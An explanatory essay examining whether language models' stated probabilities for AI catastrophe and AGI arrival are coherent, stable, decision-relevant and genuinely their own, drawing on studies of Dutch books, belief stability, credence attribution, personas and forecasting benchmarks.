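Researchers asked models for the probability that a stock's next daily return would fall in various ranges. In one example, a model gave 40.0% to one range, 38.3% to the next and 81.7% to the two combined. The first two add up to 78.3%, so someone betting at those odds could guarantee a profit by buying bets on the separate ranges and selling one on the combination. The 3.3-point gap, spread over the three bets, is a profit of 1.1 points per unit staked. Changing each probability by 1.1 points would also make them coherent, and at least one must change by that much.

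The average discrepancy ranged from 0.2 points for GPT-OSS-120B to 19.9 points for Mistral Small 3.2. If a model gave a p(doom) of 10%, a discrepancy of 0.2 points would hardly matter, but 19.9 points would make the estimate almost meaningless. Accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216, although the more coherent models tended to be more accurate.

Irrelevant remarks increased the contradictions in GPT-OSS-120B's answers, sometimes about tenfold. One such remark was "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way". Two of the worst were an uninformed guess of 70% and a remark that the user felt optimistic. Repeating the questions didn't help much, because 95% of the answers were identical in all five runs. Asking about all 14 events in one prompt removed nearly all the contradictions.

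Filbry and colleagues found the same pattern on questions about future events. For almost every combination of model and rule, more than half the sets of probabilities from separate chats allowed a Dutch book. When a model gave all the probabilities in one chat, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and one set in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

The size of the contradictions also depends on how researchers obtain the probabilities. A model's probabilities for a statement and its negation should add up to 100%. In *Beyond Calibration*, Qwen3.8-27B's totals were off by an average of 12.2 points when the model stated its probabilities and 29.3 points when they came from token probabilities. In many pairs, the token probabilities were below 50% for both the statement and its negation. The paper also cites a study in which GPT-5 followed this rule almost perfectly.

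Some contradictions may come from the training text. In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) considers text written by two equally common groups of authors. One group asserts a claim, the other denies it, and they write in different styles. A perfect text predictor uses the style of the prompt to predict which group is writing. If the style points to the right group 60% of the time, the predictor gives the claim a probability of 60% in one style and 40% in the other. More data or a larger model wouldn't remove the difference.

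People who write about AI risk also disagree, and a safety forum has a different style from a business newspaper. Suppose writers in one camp average 30% and those in the other average 2%, and the style identifies the camp 80% of the time. The predictor's average p(doom) would be 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 2% = 24.4% in the first camp's style and 7.6% in the second's. Post-training could reduce this effect in assistants, and Dragonevskiy reduced similar contradictions in small models by adding a training penalty for them.

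### Beliefs that give way under challenge

Two beliefs can have the same probability but differ in how easily they change. A model might assign the same probability to Paris being in France and Oslo being in Norway, but also treat it as plausible that Oslo is in Sweden. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) calls the belief about Oslo less stable.

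Researchers trained classifiers to judge from a model's internal activity whether it treats a statement as true, false or neither. They then prefaced a belief *P* with other statements *x* that the model doesn't reject, in the form "Given *x*, *P*". A belief's stability is the share of these statements that leave its probability above a threshold. They tested 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on factual claims about city locations, medical treatments and word definitions.

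The probability of a belief explained less than half of the variation in its stability. When users repeatedly challenged the models, less stable beliefs changed more on average in 83.3% of model-subject combinations, even among beliefs with similar probabilities. If this extends to forecasts, two models that both give a p(doom) of 10% could react very differently to a user who objects.

A more stable forecast isn't always better, though. A model's answer about where Oslo is shouldn't depend on what other claims it accepts, but its p(doom) should change if it is given evidence that developers have solved a major safety problem. A test of p(doom) would need to distinguish changes caused by relevant evidence from changes caused by mere disagreement.

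### How far the results conflict

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of models. The clearest failures in Pal and colleagues' study involve models that developers have since replaced, and Smolin and Wilder also found incoherent choices in the weaker models they tested. The models' age can't explain all of the disagreement, because Gemini 2.5 Pro usually produced matching probabilities within a single chat but often failed to do so across separate chats.

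The standards also differ. If a model always gave an event probability *p* and its opposite 110% − *p*, someone could make a guaranteed profit by betting against any pair of its answers. Its probabilities could still rank all 500 patients correctly and predict its decisions perfectly, so it would do very well on concordance.

A simple tally of Dutch books counts even a small contradiction as a failure, whereas the hidden-number method allows for noise. Yamin and colleagues' test is strict in another way, because with enough data it can detect very small amounts of missing information. So even if every model fails one of these strict tests, a model's stated probability may still predict most of its choices.

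The prompts are a third source of disagreement. Smolin and Wilder asked for reasoning before every answer, while Pal and colleagues took some of their probabilities from a single letter. No study has run all these tests on the same models with the same prompts, so we can't tell how much of the conflict each difference explains.

On balance, the evidence supports treating a capable model's stated probability as a rough guide to how it will answer and choose on similar questions, but not as an exact figure, especially when the probability is low.

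### A version for p(doom) and AGI dates

It is uncertain whether any of this holds for AI risk. Each patient profile gives a model specific evidence to assess, which a bare question about extinction does not. Concordance also requires at least two cases to rank. The kidney study had 500 patients, but "Will AI cause human extinction by 2100?" is a single case.

Bets don't work for extinction either, because nobody would be left to collect. A model that gives extinction a 30% chance could therefore sensibly decline a bet on extinction at 19 to 1. A loan partly avoids this problem, because the borrower receives money now and repays it only if humanity survives. Someone who puts the risk of extinction within ten years at 10% would break even by repaying 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11 times the loan, ignoring interest. At 5%, the figure would be 1.05. That difference is equivalent to a change in the interest rate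 of only about half a percentage point a year, so a loan is a poor way to measure the perceived risk.

Policy choices are more practical because the model can make them before anyone knows the outcome. Ordinary bets also work for AGI dates. The table shows matched prompts for *r* = 4, where the cutoff is 20%.

| Form | AI risk | AGI date |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | "How likely is AI to cause human extinction by 2100?" | "How likely is AGI by 2035?" |
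| Threshold | "Recommend the safety rule if that probability is at least 20%." | "Start the retraining programme if that probability is at least 20%." |
| Costs | "Wrongly rejecting the rule costs four times as much as wrongly adopting it." | "Wrongly delaying the programme costs four times as much as wrongly starting it." |
| Bet | None | "Gain 4 points if AGI arrives by 2035, lose 1 point if it doesn't." |

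Each prompt would need its own session. To get enough cases, a researcher could combine six deadlines, four definitions of the event and four conditions, such as slow or rapid AI progress, for a total of 96. At the average price Kauk paid, one run with 16 prompts per case would cost about $16 per model, although long reasoning could cost more.

Later deadlines can only raise the probability, so a model could rank many of these cases correctly from the year alone. Concordance should therefore use only pairs with the same deadline.

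The cutoffs would also need to suit the questions. For extinction, *r* = 49 and *r* = 99 would add cutoffs of 2% and 1%. For AGI by 2050, a model that states 40% and one that states 80% should both act at all four of Smolin and Wilder's cutoffs. A bet that gains 1 point if AGI arrives by then and loses 3 if it doesn't could tell them apart, because its cutoff is 75%.

Policy choices can reflect more than a model's probability of catastrophe, a problem that kidney screening largely avoids. A model might recommend a safety rule at every cutoff because its post-training favours caution, or it might reject the assumption that extinction is only four times as bad as an unnecessary rule because it considers extinction far worse. One check is to also ask whether to remove an existing rule if the risk is below 20%. A model that puts the risk at 10% should decline to adopt a new rule and should remove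 an existing one. If it declines the new rule but keeps the existing one, something other than its probability is affecting the choice.

Yamin and colleagues' test of whether a decision contains extra information couldn't be run until the outcomes were known. The hidden-number test and the Dutch books don't need outcomes. Andrews and Sarkar applied theirs to stock returns two, five and ten years ahead, and found average contradictions of 0.7 to 0.8 points in the model they tested.

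A researcher could also test whether new evidence changes both a model's stated probability and its recommendation. Suppose a model gives a 40% probability of AGI by 2035 and, in a separate session, rates a hypothetical research breakthrough as three times as likely if AGI arrives by then as if it doesn't. When told that the breakthrough has happened, the model should raise its probability to about 67%. If the instruction is to start the retraining programme at 50% or more, its recommendation should change from waiting to starting. A model that had memorised "40%" could pass the matched decisions by comparing that number with each cutoff, but would fail this test unless it also updated the number.

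## Whether the number is the model's own judgment

Calling 10% a model's own judgment can mean that the model has a credence of 10%, that it reached this credence by weighing the evidence itself, or that 10% is about right. A model could have a credence without weighing any evidence, as a child can believe the Sun is 150 million kilometres away because a teacher said so. It could also weigh the evidence carefully and still be badly wrong. And a number can be accurate without anyone believing it, like the times in a printed tide table.

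### Does the model have a credence?

*On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) defends three claims about researchers who describe models as confident or unsure.

Their semantic thesis is that researchers generally mean it literally when they say a model is confident. "The model is 75% confident that Fincher directed *Fight Club*" is about a film, so it can't be shorthand for the probability of the next token. Many of the researchers also aim to build honest models, not just to get useful numbers, and a model can be honest about its confidence only if it has some.

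Keeling and Street's metaphysical thesis is that models plausibly have credences, or degrees of confidence, but the evidence is inconclusive. They give little weight to what models report about themselves, since training teaches models to imitate how people talk. They are more interested in experiments with probes, small separate networks that predict from a model's internal activity whether a statement is true. Probes do better than chance, so the activity contains information about truth. But probes would also succeed if the model's desires happened to line up with the truth, and distinguishing true from false statements doesn't show that a model has degrees of confidence.

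The epistemic thesis is the sceptical claim that even if models have credences, current methods may fail to measure them. A stated probability depends on chance, so a model with a credence of 10% could write 5% or 20%. The distribution of repeated answers also depends on settings the user chooses, such as temperature and top-p. Top-p restricts the choice of each token to the smallest set whose combined probability exceeds *p*. With *p* near zero, almost every run gives the same answer, although the model itself hasn't changed. Keeling and Street think setting both temperature and top-p to 1 would avoid the distortion, but they know of no mechanism that guarantees the answers would then reflect the model's credence.

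Token probabilities have a different problem, because they apply to words, while credences apply to propositions. Suppose a model asked whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100 gives "Yes" a probability of 2%, "Sure" 1%, "No" 57%, "Unlikely" 30%, "Perhaps" 8% and unrelated words 2%. The table applies three rules that Keeling and Street reject.

| Rule for the credence | Result | Their objection |
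|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Yes" | 2% | Other words also mean yes |
| Total for all words that mean yes | 3% | The totals for yes and no don't add up to 100% |
| Total for yes, divided by the total for yes and no | 3/60 = 5% | "Unlikely" and "Perhaps" also express a view |

Rewording the question would change all three results.

The argument is weaker against stated probabilities, because averaging several runs reduces the noise. Keeling and Street accept that people's reports of their confidence vary in a similar way. Averaging can't remove a systematic error, though. If post-training taught every assistant to write moderate numbers whatever its credence, the average of a thousand runs would still be biased.

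Interpretationists reply more radically that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it predicts its behaviour well enough. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply this view to language models. If interpretationism is right, there is no further hidden fact about what a model believes that a measurement could fail to capture, and Smolin and Wilder's success in predicting a capable model's choices from a single number is direct evidence of belief. When they fitted their formulas to two subject areas and predicted choices in the third, the formulas still explained roughly 60–80% of the variance for the best models.

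Keeling and Street would probably not be satisfied by predictive success alone, because they understand a credence as a real mental state that causes behaviour, and prediction doesn't establish a cause. Smolin and Wilder say that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models have beliefs. In practice, someone reading a p(doom) figure needs to know whether it predicts what else the model will say and recommend, and this hasn't been tested. Interpretationism also doesn't identify where a belief came from, so a model that copied 10% from a survey and acted on it consistently would count as believing it.

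### The echo argument

The case against independent judgment has three premises:

1. The models' training text contains published estimates of p(doom).
2. The models' answers lie near the centre of those estimates.
3. Nothing independent of those estimates explains the answers.

If all three are true, the models are probably repeating what people have written. Kauk similarly suggests that the models' 10% is an average of human writing, shaped by alignment training.

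The claim about training text is almost certainly true for most of the models, since the surveys have been public for years and people often quote them. The claim about the centre is easy to meet, because the central figures in the human surveys range from 0.38% to 16.2%, and almost any answer in that range would be near one of them.

The narrow spread of answers is also hard to explain if models simply repeat individual researchers' estimates, because some models would then answer 0% and others 70%. Hardly any do, so if models are repeating anything, it is an average. Something must then produce that average, possibly post-training that discourages extreme answers.

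That leaves the claim that nothing else explains the number. Three of Kauk's findings bear on it:

- **References to experts.** The 18% of explanations that mention experts or surveys don't show where the number came from, and silence in the rest doesn't show that surveys played no part. Kauk did not analyse the models' earlier reasoning.
- **Agreement.** Newer models' estimates are closer together. We would expect this if newer models share more training text, but also if better models converge on the same reading of the evidence, so it favours neither explanation much.
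- **Price.** More expensive models give higher estimates. If every model recited the same remembered figure, price should make no difference.

More expensive models give higher estimates, which is the best evidence that models aren't simply repeating published numbers. Kauk raises the possibility that capable models' estimates draw on information about their own abilities, but says the data don't show this. If they did, newer models should also give higher estimates, since they are generally more capable than older ones at the same price, but Kauk found no clear rise with release date. Expensive models might instead have memorized more of the specialist writing on AI risk, which probably contains higher numbers than the surveys. Even the most expensive models' typical estimate, 13.2%, is below the researchers' mean.

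Kauk's results therefore count against the simplest version of the argument, in which models recite one figure. They leave open whether models repeat their training data in a more complicated way.

### People also get their numbers by reading

Hardly anyone who states a p(doom) worked it out alone. If a policy analyst reads ten books and three surveys and then says 10%, we would call that the analyst's own judgment. So a model's number can still be its own judgment even if the model learned from other people's writing.

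The analyst's estimate is a judgment because of how it responds to reasons. The analyst gives a large survey more weight than a forum comment, and knows how much new evidence it would take to change the estimate. Suppose one person has seen a treatment work in 2 of 8 patients and another has seen it work in 16 of 64. Both put its success rate at 25%. If it then works in all of the next eight patients, the first person's estimate rises to 10/16, or 62.5%, while the second's rises only to 24/72, or 33%, because it was based on more evidence.

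*Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) tested whether models keep track of this difference. It gave nine open models, with 8 to 397 billion parameters, the same information in different forms, such as individual outcomes, a summary or a stated rate. The models with 8 to 12 billion parameters gave a summary as much weight as a few dozen individual observations, whether it reported 8 or 64. The weight given to a stated rate depended on how the question was worded. With one wording, no amount of evidence moved a model's answer away from the stated rate. With another, which had the same correct answer, the rate counted as much as 54 observations. The largest models' answers were no closer to the evidence than those of the smallest.

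The study concludes that models store an answer without the evidence behind it, and work out how much weight to give it each time from the text in their context. If p(doom) works the same way, a model could write 10% without any record of whether the figure came from 1,321 researchers or one blog post. The finding is the strongest evidence here that models don't weigh the evidence themselves, although it comes from rates of repeated events, which are much simpler than AI risk.

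Text can still give a model something that behaves like a belief. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports that training open models on the immediate reactions of someone with a particular core belief changed much more than those reactions. In two of the three subjects studied, the instilled belief also predicted behaviour outside the questionnaire that measured it. A model might acquire a view of AI risk in this way, and act on it, without having assessed the arguments.

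Shared reading also affects how much the agreement of 241 models is worth. If *n* forecasters make errors of equal size with a correlation of *ρ* between any two, their average is only as accurate as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent forecasters. For 241 models with a correlation of 0.5, this is about two. With a correlation of 0.1, it is about ten. The true correlation for p(doom) is unknown, but models that learned from much the same text could easily be wrong in the same direction.

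### Training without the published estimates

Kauk proposes testing whether the models' estimates persist when developers withhold published estimates from training. One way would be to train two models with the same method, one on the full training text and one on the same text without documents that give a figure for p(doom). Both sets of text would still include arguments about AI risk. If both models averaged about 10%, the published figures would not be necessary to explain that answer. If the first averaged about 10% and the second averaged 1% or 40%, the argument that models echo published figures would be much stronger.

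A filter that removes published estimates from the training data would have to catch phrases such as "one in ten" and "a coin flip" as well as percentages. Post-training could also bring the figures back, through human raters who know them or other models trained on them. And a model might write 10% for any alarming but unlikely event, so researchers should also ask it about invented catastrophes. The biggest obstacle is the cost of training a leading model twice, and a small model may be too weak to weigh the arguments. No one appears to have published such an experiment.

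Telling an existing model to ignore the surveys would be far cheaper. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested this kind of instruction on nine models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 477 questions from Metaculus tournaments. They told the models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. Some questions were resolved before any of the models' training data ended, so the models had to pretend not to know the outcome. The rest were resolved later, so the models really didn't know.

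If pretending had fully worked, the models would have been equally accurate on both groups, but the instruction closed only 48% of the accuracy gap. It closed 91% of the gap on business questions but 33% on politics and geopolitics, perhaps because knowledge of heavily reported events is harder to suppress.

Differences in difficulty don't seem to explain the remaining gap. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered the outcomes, had a Brier score of 0.136 on questions from late 2024. GPT-5.1, whose training data did not, scored 0.204 on the same questions. On questions where neither model could know the outcome, DeepSeek did slightly worse than GPT-5.1.

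Reading the models' reasoning didn't reveal the problem. Among models trained specifically to reason, 98.8% of the reasoning texts didn't refer to anything after the cutoff, yet these models had a larger gap than the others. So published estimates may have influenced the numbers in Kauk's study even though most of the explanations don't mention experts.

Telling a model to ignore the surveys is no substitute for training it without them. The same doubt applies to the Opper poll, in which models were told to build their own estimates without using anyone else's. Opinions might be easier to set aside than the known outcomes Li and colleagues studied. But p(doom) figures are widely repeated, and in their study the instruction seems to have worked least well on widely repeated information.

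### Whose belief would it be?

Anyone who writes a headline about "Claude's p(doom)" assumes that one thing called Claude has the belief. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) compare several candidates for what that thing is. One is the model, defined by its weights. Another is a single conversation, or "virtual instance", regardless of which computers process it. They also propose two views based on personas, which are stable characters such as the helpful assistant. A persona could be a separate mind in each conversation, or one mind that appears in every conversation where the character is active.

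The choice affects what repeated answers mean.

| Who has the belief | One chat answers 6%, another 12% | Average of five chats |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | One believer, measured with noise | Estimate of that believer's credence |
| A single conversation | Two believers who may disagree | Small poll of five believers |
| A persona within one conversation | Two believers, or more if the character changes | Small poll of at least five believers |
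| A persona across conversations | One believer with separate branches | Summary of those branches |

Beckmann and Butlin report that earlier philosophers denied that the weights are what holds a model's beliefs, because the same weights behave so differently in different contexts. Smolin and Wilder found that about half the variation in answers comes from the reasoning text. This suggests that the conversation matters, but that different conversations with one model still have much in common.

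The case for personas comes partly from how assistants are made. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a model first learns to simulate many characters, and post-training then selects and refines one, the Assistant. Beckmann and Butlin also ran a small experiment on a conversation in which the open model Qwen 3 32B had drifted into describing itself as conscious. When they asked who it was, it called itself a "ghost in the machine" all ten times. After they edited the internal activity stored from its earlier replies, without changing any words, it called itself a language model all ten times.

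Forecasting prompts often give the model a persona, so the answer may be what the model thinks that character would say rather than its own judgment. Davide and colleagues, for example, told their models to act as superforecasters. Beckmann and Butlin cite work in which models played historical figures convincingly while their internal representations of what is true stayed largely the same. However, in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, the instilled beliefs carried over to roles that the training had not used, keeping 44–88% of their strength.

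There may also be nobody who holds the belief. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, call this view illusionism and attribute it to the philosopher Jonathan Birch. On this view, the character is the user's projection. Birch argues that little more than the transcript connects one step of a conversation to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that a model also draws on stored internal activity, which carries far more information than the words do. That is a good answer to Birch's claim about what connects the steps, but it doesn't show that the stored activity is a belief.

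### The forecasting record

Accuracy is easier to study, because forecasts of ordinary events can be scored. Several AI systems are now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy on ForecastBench, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026). The best one, from the company Cassi AI, was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction platforms.

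The human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024, and the institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with forecasts on newer questions. *Not So Fast*, a reply from Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that the human forecasters worked largely alone and updated their forecasts little, although discussion and updating are central to how superforecasters work.

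Metaculus provides a more up-to-date comparison, because its professional forecasters and bots answer the same new questions each season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the average score per question of a team of the best bots against a team of professionals, where zero is a tie.

| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
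| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The summer difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. Bots also compete against the public in the Metaculus Cup, and *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that they held five of the top ten places, including first, in late August.

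Some of this success may come from copying the crowd's forecasts. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts on ForecastBench had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that none of 527 ForecastBench forecasters reliably beat the market price after correcting for the number of tests. The superforecasters' median didn't either, so this is a weakness of the comparison as much as of the AI systems.

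The forecasting record also belongs to systems that differ somewhat from the chatbots people ask about doom. The leading systems often search for news, combine several models and revise their answers, whereas Kauk's models had no web access. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the leading systems.

### Does the skill carry over to p(doom) and AGI dates?

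One argument that AI systems' forecasting skill extends to questions about AI is that they now match skilled humans on a variety of other questions. Forecasting interest rates, wars and sports results requires finding relevant precedents, judging how fast trends will continue and combining conflicting evidence, and those abilities should also help with forecasting AI. The systems have improved rapidly on new questions, so they probably don't succeed only by remembering answers. If we trust a human forecaster's view of AGI more because of a good record elsewhere, then to be consistent we should give an AI system some credit for the same record.

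One objection is that p(doom) and AGI dates differ from the questions in that record much more than interest rates differ from sports results. Forecasters learn about short-term questions from thousands of outcomes, but nobody has ever scored a forecast of human extinction. P(doom) also depends on a chain of conditional questions, such as how risky AGI would be if it arrived soon. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement but still considered the systems worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions.

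Forecasters may be worse at predicting AI progress than other things. According to Alexander, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In summer 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of a set of famous mathematics problems, by the end of the year, and AI solved one. That result favours a forecast of 50% over theirs by ten to one, although Alexander picked the example afterwards. Some experts disagree that AI is especially hard to forecast.

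P(doom) also has no market price for a system to start from. The nearest equivalent is a survey of experts, so a system that usually stays close to market prices would stay close to published estimates instead. Even a good forecaster could therefore produce the pattern that the echo argument describes.

The case that forecasting skill transfers is stronger for AGI dates than for p(doom). Forecasters can check their predictions of benchmark scores, new abilities and other steps towards AGI every few months, and move their dates earlier if progress keeps outpacing their predictions. They have no comparable series of outcomes to show whether a p(doom) of 10% is too high or too low.
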